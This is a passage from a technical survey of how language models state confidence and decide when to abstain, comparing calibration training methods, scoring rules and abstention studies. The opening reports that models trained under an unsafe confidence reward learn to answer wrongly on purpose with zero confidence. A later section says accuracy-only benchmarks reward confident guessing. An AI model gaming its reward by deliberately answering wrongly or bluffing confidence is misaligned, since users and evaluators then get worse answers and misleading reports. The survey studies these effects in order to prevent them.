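| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | $p^2$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice Brier | $p(2p-1)$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | $p-H(p)$ | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | $-p(1-p)$ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With twice the Brier penalty, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward when $p$ is below 0.5, so the model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. With the log score, the break-even point is about 0.65. As expected from this incentive, the relative drop in accuracy was largest on the hard questions. Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with zero confidence.

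A reward is safe if answers that are more likely to be right receive a higher expected reward. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer at confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Under a proper score, the expected reward for honest confidence is $cf(c)+(1-c)g(c)$, and its slope is $f(c)-g(c)$. The reward is therefore safe as long as a right answer receives more than a wrong one at the same confidence. The gap is smallest at zero confidence, where RLCR gives 0 for both. Doubling the Brier penalty gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes the reward unsafe at low confidence.

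A bounded score is therefore safe only if the reward for correctness is large enough. The log score can also be made safe. When Tan and colleagues multiplied it by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training. To guarantee safety, they recommend also limiting confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203.

The incentive to answer wrongly doesn't always take effect. Doubling the Brier penalty barely changed accuracy on one mathematics dataset but reduced it to almost zero on a harder one. Checking accuracy on hard questions separately can reveal a loss that an average could hide.

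### Training confidence separately

*ConfTuner*, by Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), avoids reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, and the training code reads the probability $w_i$ that it would write each confidence $i$ from 0 to 100. The loss is the average Brier penalty over those possible replies:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100}w_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. Training used 2,000 examples and took four minutes on four graphics processors. Averaged over five datasets, ECE for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.277 to 0.108 and AUROC rose from 0.592 to 0.674. Both measures also improved on average for Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, so the method did more than rescale the models' confidence.

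Ma and colleagues separate confidence from reasoning during reinforcement learning. They argue that training an overconfident model for accuracy and calibration together pulls its weights in conflicting directions. Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), has the model write its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards. Correctness determines the updates for the reasoning tokens, and a separate reward determines those for the confidence tokens. Over five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 57.3% and 0.258 without the separation.

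The confidence reward in DCPO is not a proper score, as Tan and colleagues point out. It penalises the absolute distance from a target that mixes the model's success rate on the question with the correctness of the particular answer. Suppose the success rate is 70%, the two parts have equal weights, and the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. The average target is 0.70, but the average absolute penalty is lowest at the median, so the best report is 0.85. With a squared penalty on the same target, the best report would be 0.70.

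### Better calibration with worse ranking

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence values that the model sometimes writes. If a model writes the same number 99% of the time, training rarely tests any other value. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that, before training, three reasoning models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their replies.

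Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. For each question, they sample 50 replies from the model and calculate the same kind of mixed target, with equal weights. They select equal numbers of replies for each target value, so that the training covers the whole confidence scale. The model learns the confidence targets from all the selected replies, but the reasoning only from correct ones.

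The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B on eight datasets outside mathematics, after it was trained on mathematics. The last column is the Brier score from stating the model's overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 | 0.452 | 0.248 |
| CalibSFT | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 | 0.292 | 0.249 |
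| RLCR | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 | 0.311 | 0.246 |
| DCPO | 44.0% | 0.324 | 0.681 | 0.329 | 0.246 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 | 0.232 | 0.248 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 44.8% | 0.173 | 0.728 | 0.217 | 0.247 |

CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE but made the ranking worse. Anyone judging by ECE alone would miss that the original model is better for finding errors. Wang and colleagues attribute the worse ranking to supervised training's limited ability to generalise. On mathematics, however, AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.799.

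None of the three methods on its own beat a constant confidence on these datasets. Of the three other methods that Wang and colleagues tried, two also did not beat a constant, and the third only just did. Combining CalibSFT with either form of reinforcement learning beat a constant and gave the best AUROC.

Wang and colleagues' results also cast doubt on how much separating the rewards helps. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR reduced accuracy from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, while DCPO preserved it. On Wang and colleagues' mathematics benchmarks, RLCR was slightly more accurate than DCPO (65.3% against 64.7%) and ranked answers better, though DCPO had the lower ECE. Both groups trained Qwen3-8B on problems from the same collection, so the difference may come from details of the training.

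### One model trained under five scoring rules

Proper scores all favour honest reports, but they penalise errors differently. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, each with a different proper score as its reward. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing. The models predicted whether an event would happen, not whether their own answers were right.

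They split the improvement in Brier score into three parts. *Bias* is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low, *information* is the useful signal in the forecasts, and *noise* is variation unrelated to the outcome. The last three columns give each part's estimated contribution as a percentage of the original Brier score. A negative figure means the change made the forecasts worse.

| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
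|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | | | |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta, weighted to low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta, weighted to the middle | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

For all five rewards, more than half of the estimated gain came from reducing bias, which recalibration might have achieved with less compute. Noise can also be reduced without training. Taking the median of five forecasts from the untrained model lowered its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179 and raised its AUROC to 0.742, about the same as a single forecast from the log-trained model. Extra information is the part of the gain that most clearly justifies training.

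The small differences in total score are not reliable. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training three times each, and the average AUROC was 0.740 for both. Brier training still added more information, while log training still reduced bias and noise more. These results cover one model and one set of training options, so they are not a reason to prefer either score in general.

### Matching the repair to the fault

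The operator should run the checks below on questions not used in the repair. After training, accuracy may have changed, so the operator should also account for each model's outcome uncertainty when comparing recalibrated Brier scores as described earlier.

| Diagnosis | Repair | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Too high or too low overall, with good AUROC | Platt scaling, or temperature scaling if the values are only too extreme | Miscalibration falls and AUROC stays the same |
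| Wrong by different amounts at different values | Smoothed isotonic regression, with at least a few hundred answers | Miscalibration falls and discrimination does not |
| Ranking consistently reversed | Reverse the order, then recalibrate | AUROC is above 0.5 on new questions |
| Errors that cancel between topics | A separate map for each topic | The gap shrinks within each topic and overall discrimination rises |
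| Forecasts that vary from sample to sample | Average or take the median of several | The combined forecast has a better Brier score and AUROC |
| Poor discrimination, but another signal does better | Switch signals and recalibrate | Discrimination rises on the same answers |
| Poor discrimination from every signal | Train with a safe confidence reward, after supervised training if the model uses few values | Discrimination rises as a share of its maximum, and accuracy on hard questions holds |
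| Good results in testing, poor results in use | Grade new answers from actual use and refit | Miscalibration falls on a later batch of those answers |

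## Judging whether a model abstains when it should

A system can have accurate confidence and still answer questions it should decline. Whether it should decline depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and a wrong answer about a drug dose usually does more harm than one about a film. Once an operator has quantified that harm, a short calculation gives the minimum confidence the system needs to answer.

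### The threshold rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $t/(1-t)$ points and abstaining earns 0, where $t$ lies between 0 and 1. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only when $p>t$, so the system should answer only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. A penalty of 1 point corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 points to 0.75, and a penalty of 9 points to 0.9.

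Suppose $t=0.75$ and a system gives a group of answers a confidence of 0.9, but only 60% of them are right. If the stated confidence were accurate, the answers would earn an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points each. They actually average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Recalibration would lower the confidence to 0.6, which is below $t$, so the system would abstain and earn 0.

Researchers use several versions of this rule. Some give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining. Others give $1-t$, $-t$ and 0, respectively. The threshold is the same in every version. The scores below use the first scale unless otherwise noted.

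### The Brier score as a sum over thresholds

The threshold rule is closely related to the Brier score. Suppose a system answers whenever its confidence $c$ exceeds $t$, with a penalty of $t$ for each wrong answer it gives and $1-t$ for each correct answer it withholds. The total penalty is how far the system falls short of perfect selection, on the scale where a correct answer scores $1-t$.

The system gives a wrong answer at every threshold below $c$, and withholds a right one at every threshold above $c$. Adding up the charges over all thresholds gives

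$$\int_0^c t\,dt=\frac{c^2}{2}\quad\text{for a wrong answer,}$$
$$\int_c^1(1-t)\,dt=\frac{(1-c)^2}{2}\quad\text{for a right one.}$$

Doubling these gives the squared errors $c^2$ and $(1-c)^2$. If $L_t$ is the average charge at threshold $t$, then

$$\mathrm{BS}=2\int_0^1 L_t\,dt .$$

The Brier score therefore gives every threshold equal weight. Other proper scores use different weights, a result that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces to earlier work by Mark Schervish and others. For the log score, the weight at threshold $t$ is $1/(t(1-t))$, which is largest near 0 and 1.

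The formula also shows at which thresholds overconfidence leads to worse decisions. For the answers stated at 0.9 but right 60% of the time, this happens only at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, where the system answers but should abstain. At each threshold $t$ in this range, answering adds $t-0.6$ to the average loss. Twice the integral of that added loss is 0.3² = 0.09, which equals the group's miscalibration. An abstention test at $t=0.5$ would not detect the overconfidence, because the system should answer whether its confidence is 0.6 or 0.9, and neither would a test at $t=0.95$, because it should abstain at both.

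### A score that emphasizes strict thresholds

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, average the points from the threshold rule over all values of $t$ to get the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS). A right answer with confidence $c$ earns $c$, and a wrong one earns $c+\ln(1-c)$. Higher is better. In terms of the charges above,

$$\mathrm{BAS}=\text{accuracy}-\int_0^1\frac{L_t}{1-t}\,dt,$$

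so a charge at $t=0.99$ counts 50 times as much as the same charge at $t=0.5$. Wu and colleagues list a basis in decisions as something the Brier and log scores lack. The integrals show that all three scores come from the same decisions with different weights.

The weighting can separate models that score almost the same on other metrics. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (0.681 and 0.688) and almost the same error rate averaged over coverage levels. But Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because more of Llama's wrong answers had confidence near 1.

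All 12 models that Wu and colleagues tested had a negative BAS on SimpleQA. Isotonic recalibration brought the score close to zero for five of them. The last column below shows the BAS a model would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. For accuracy $a$, this is $a+(1-a)\ln(1-a)$.

| Model | Accuracy | BAS as stated | BAS after recalibration | Constant confidence |
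|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Recalibration, which Wu and colleagues present as a simple way to get more reliable confidence, removed nearly all the damage from overconfidence. But the recalibrated systems scored about the same as they would have by giving every question the same confidence. Recalibration mostly made them decline nearly every question, and did not help them identify the ones they could answer.

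Like the log score, BAS is sensitive to extreme values, and a wrong answer with a confidence of 1 scores minus infinity. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses BAS to evaluate AI agents, warns that a single near-certain error can dominate the result.

### Three faults behind a bad decision

The Brier score, the log score and BAS all assume that the system acts on its confidence, but a model that decides for itself when to abstain may not. In the invented example below, half the questions are easy and half are hard. The model answers 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly, and the threshold is 0.75.

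| System | Confidence (easy, hard) | Questions answered | Points per question | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good confidence, rule followed | 0.90, 0.50 | Easy half | 0.30 | 0.170 |
| Miscalibrated confidence | 0.98, 0.85 | All | −0.20 | 0.234 |
| Poor discrimination | 0.70, 0.70 | None | 0 | 0.210 |
| Decisions ignore confidence | 0.90, 0.50 | All | −0.20 | 0.170 |

Miscalibration and poor discrimination call for the repairs described earlier. If a model's decisions to abstain don't depend on its confidence, the operator can apply the threshold in outside code instead. The Brier score can't detect this fault, because the model's stated probabilities are as good as those of the system that follows the threshold rule.

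Two numbers describe the decisions themselves: coverage and *selective risk*, the share of the given answers that are wrong. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, combine them in a formula that on the scale used here becomes

$$\text{points per question}=\text{coverage}\times\frac{1-\text{selective risk}-t}{1-t}.$$

For the system with good confidence, this is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.30. A system can easily lower its selective risk by answering only a few safe questions, so an evaluator should always report selective risk with coverage.

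The evaluator can tell the faults apart by asking every question twice. The first time, the model has to answer, and the evaluator collects its confidence and measures miscalibration and discrimination. The second time, the model may abstain under a stated rule. Comparing its decisions with the recalibrated confidence from the first run shows whether it follows the rule.

### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

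A benchmark that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else applies the threshold rule with $t=0$, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such scoring is why false but plausible answers survive post-training. In the paper's example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so even guessing like this slightly raises expected accuracy.

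Kalai and colleagues compare two models. Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never makes up an answer. Model B is similar but always guesses when unsure. B scores higher on any benchmark that counts only correct answers, as most leading benchmarks do. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding a few hallucination tests would help, and want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

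A model won't necessarily abstain correctly just because a benchmark rewards it for doing so, even though the arithmetic of the incentive is sound. Kalai and colleagues also proposed stating the threshold in the prompt, and tested this in later work (2026) with four leading models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Moon reports the scores in the table. The last column follows from the coverage formula, since a model with a given negative score has the highest possible accuracy if it answered every question.

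| Model | Points at $t=0.75$ | Points at $t=0.9$ | Highest possible accuracy of its answers at $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 | 77% |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 | 80% |

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. At $t=0.9$, they would still have scored higher by never answering, because at most 80% of their answers were right and the rule required over 90%. The scores don't show whether the models were overconfident or failed to follow the rule.

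### One format line and five thresholds

Moon's study (November 2026) was designed to separate those causes. It covers 12 open checkpoints from four model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. Each family contributes a version after SFT, one after preference training and the final release. The models answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA under a rule that specified the threshold and the score for abstaining.

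For half the questions, Moon also added one line to the prompt telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows average abstention rates.

| Prompt | No rule | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.75$ | $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the format line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the format line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At $t=0.75$, the format line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. The rule requires more abstention at a stricter threshold, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line (95% interval 0.4 to 1.2) and by 5.5 points without it. Other wording changes also had large effects. At $t=0.75$, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

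Looking at individual questions helps to check whether the models were following the rule, which the 91% alone can't establish. A model that follows the rule and whose belief about an answer stays fixed won't decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Without the format line, the share of questions with such a reversal ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% across checkpoints. Some of these reversals could be noise, or the stated threshold might have changed the model's belief.

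With the format line, reversals were rare, and the model could be following the thresholds even though its abstention rate was flat. A model that assigned nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being correct would abstain on almost every question at all three thresholds. OLMo 3's final version would have to assign chances that low on 483 of the 500 questions. Those estimates would be too low, because recalibrated P(True) put far more answers above 0.5. Abstention also had little room to rise from 93%. But four other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and the stricter threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

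Moon next supplied the missing probability in a prompt that also contained the model's own answer and the rule, and the model had to choose whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model that responds gradually around the right threshold could also score low (0.22, or 0.05 if its response is very gradual), so a low score alone doesn't prove that a model ignores the threshold. But the points at which the models were equally likely to answer or abstain were also wrong. When the threshold rose by 0.40, these points rose by only 0.07 to 0.31 in OLMo 3 and SmolLM3, and fell in Tülu 3. The result is clearest for OLMo 3, because Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own P(True) as to the number in the prompt. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46 on a smaller version of this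 test, yet its abstention on real questions rose by only 3.4 points.

The evidence is less clear on whether the models declined the right questions. On average, they withheld more correct answers than a P(True) ranking would have at the same coverage. But some checkpoints withheld fewer, and the comparison changed with the grader and with the treatment of answers that differed between prompts.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

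Moon also tested the repair for decisions that ignore confidence. The models had to answer every question, and an outside rule released an answer only if its recalibrated P(True) exceeded $t$. The next table compares this rule with the format line on the same 500 questions, with results averaged over the 12 checkpoints.

| Threshold | Coverage: format line | Coverage: outside rule | Accuracy: format line | Accuracy: outside rule | Points: format line | Points: outside rule |
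|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.05 | 0.01 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the outside rule did clearly better for every checkpoint. At 0.75 the difference could be chance, and at 0.9 regrading about three replies per checkpoint could erase it. When both methods answered the same number of questions, P(True) did not choose clearly better ones, so the gain at 0.5 probably came from answering more. Perfect selection would have scored about 0.47 at every threshold, which leaves a lot of room for better discrimination.

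The rule also depends on labels from the right kind of question. When Moon fitted the recalibration on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at $t=0.75$, the system answered 29% of questions and scored 0.28 points per question below the format line. Declining every question would have scored higher. When the recalibration was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the outside rule was cautious and still beat the format line at $t=0.5$. For OLMo 3, 100 labelled questions were too few to beat constant abstention at $t=0.75$, but 200 were enough.

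*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in larger models. Its test, RiskEval, tells the model the penalty for a wrong answer, which can be as high as 100 points. At that penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. Abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose, even when the prompt told models to use their confidence to decide. The table gives results for four of the ten models on HLE, a collection of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are normalized so that a wrong answer loses about 1 point and always abstaining scores 0.

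| Model | Average stated confidence | Model decides | Threshold on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 0.94 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have reliable estimates of their uncertainty but fail to act on them. The improvement from the outside threshold supports the claim about acting on them. But calling the estimates reliable overstates their quality on these questions, where ECE ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. Even with the threshold replacing the models' faulty decisions, all ten models scored below zero because many wrong answers had a stated confidence above it. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, mainly because its lower confidence made the system decline nearly every question.

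### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that models can use their confidence to decide when to abstain, although the results above could suggest otherwise. They converted SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions and measured token-level confidence before offering any option to abstain. They then gave GPT-4o a fifth option, to abstain, which it chose on 56.6% of questions. Its earlier confidence predicted these choices far better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

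To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B as it read a question. They added or subtracted the difference between its average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

The way Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence weakens the causal claim. They defined it as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the change they added may have directly pushed the model away from the abstention option, as well as acting through its confidence.

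The experiment also shows that this abstention helped little. Gemma's confidence influenced its decisions but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. As coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The extra answers were therefore right about 51% of the time, not much worse than those Gemma gave when it was most cautious.

Kumaran and colleagues then gave GPT-4o explicit thresholds, and its abstention rose with them. From their fitted model, the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

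$$T=1.8c-97.6,$$

where $c$ is its confidence in percent. Following the instruction would mean $T=c$. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time when the threshold was only 46%.

This fits with the flatter results from RiskEval and Moon. Models seem to have their own tendency to abstain based on confidence, and an instruction may shift it, but not to the level specified. The form of the instruction also matters. RiskEval gave penalties and left the model to work out the threshold, while Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold and offered abstaining as a numbered option. Gemma barely responded to the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, so they tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. They also left out Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained only 4% of the time.

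### Abstention before and after preference training

Moon's checkpoints also show how preference training changed confidence and decisions. The first three columns of numbers are changes from SFT to preference training, measured on 500 multiple-choice questions. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. The last column is the score on the 1,000 short-answer questions at $t=0.75$, without the format line.

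| Model | Overconfidence | AUROC | ECE after temperature scaling | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | +0.078 | −0.015 | −0.006 | −0.79 → −0.28 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.135 | −0.008 | −0.004 | −0.92 → −0.80 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +0.064 | −0.016 | +0.006 | −0.58 → −0.42 |
| SmolLM3 3B | +0.094 | +0.007 | −0.015 | −1.08 → −0.94 |

Overconfidence rose in all four families, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy and discrimination barely changed. Temperature scaling removed the added miscalibration. This is close to the before-and-after comparison that earlier studies of post-training lacked, and it supports the view that preference training mainly stretches the scale of token-level confidence.

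Yet decisions improved in every family. OLMo 3 abstained on 70% of questions instead of 48%, and the coverage formula implies that the accuracy of its answers rose from about 37% to 52%. In the other three families, abstention changed by 5 points or less and accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points. The confidence and decision scores come from different question formats, so they don't conflict, but an evaluator who measured only overconfidence would have expected worse decisions. All the decision scores remain below 0, the score for always abstaining. The four families share some training data and methods, so they are not independent tests.

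### Training a model or a separate selector

Training can also target the decision to abstain. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or decline at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, using recalibrated P(True) to decide which it should do. At 0.5, the trained model answered 31% of questions. At 0.3, a more lenient threshold absent from its training, it answered only 17%. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding a line that asked for a short reply raised that to over 90%. A model trained on four thresholds instead of two did answer less as the threshold rose, but the same line still undid its abstention.

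Terven and colleagues compared two kinds of training on Qwen3-14B. The first used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for correct answers, penalized it for errors and gave it 0 for abstaining. The second left the original model unchanged and trained a copy as a *selector*, which reads a question and a proposed answer and estimates whether the answer is correct. The baseline was a filter using the original model's recalibrated P(True).

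Reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results. Averaged over two thresholds and three training runs, its four variants scored between −0.027 and 0.009 on TriviaQA, on a scale where a correct answer earns $1-t$ at threshold $t$. The filter scored 0.024 and the selector 0.042. One obstacle is that training compares each sampled response with the others to the same question. If every sample is an answer, raising the threshold lowers all their rewards equally, so their comparison doesn't change. The model learns about the penalty for errors only from questions where it sometimes abstains.

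The next table shows results for the filter and the selector at each threshold, with points converted to the scale used elsewhere. NQ-Open is a second set of factual questions, which neither method used in training.

| Questions | Threshold | Filter: coverage | Risk | Points | Selector: coverage | Risk | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 40% | 23% | 0.14 | 41% | 16% | 0.22 |
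| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.00 | 21% | 11% | 0.05 |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 21% | 63% | −0.17 | 15% | 46% | −0.05 |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | −0.01 | 4% | 34% | −0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.65 on TriviaQA, the selector answered about as many questions as the filter but made fewer errors. Its advantage came from better discrimination, with AUROC rising from 0.779 to 0.852. Terven and colleagues confirmed this with a control that used the selector's training labels only to rescale the original P(True). The control scored almost the same as the filter, so the extra labels did not help without a better signal.

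On NQ-Open, the selector still ranked answers much better than the filter (AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648), but both lost points overall. A threshold of 0.65 should release only answers with more than a 65% chance of being right, but just 54% of those the selector released were correct, so its calibration from TriviaQA had not carried over. Strict grading exaggerated the shortfall. A partial review found 19 correct answers that the grader had marked wrong, and correcting the reviewed labels brought the selector's score close enough to zero that chance could explain the remaining loss. Before relying on such a selector for a new set of questions, an operator should refit its calibration and check that it scores better than always abstaining.
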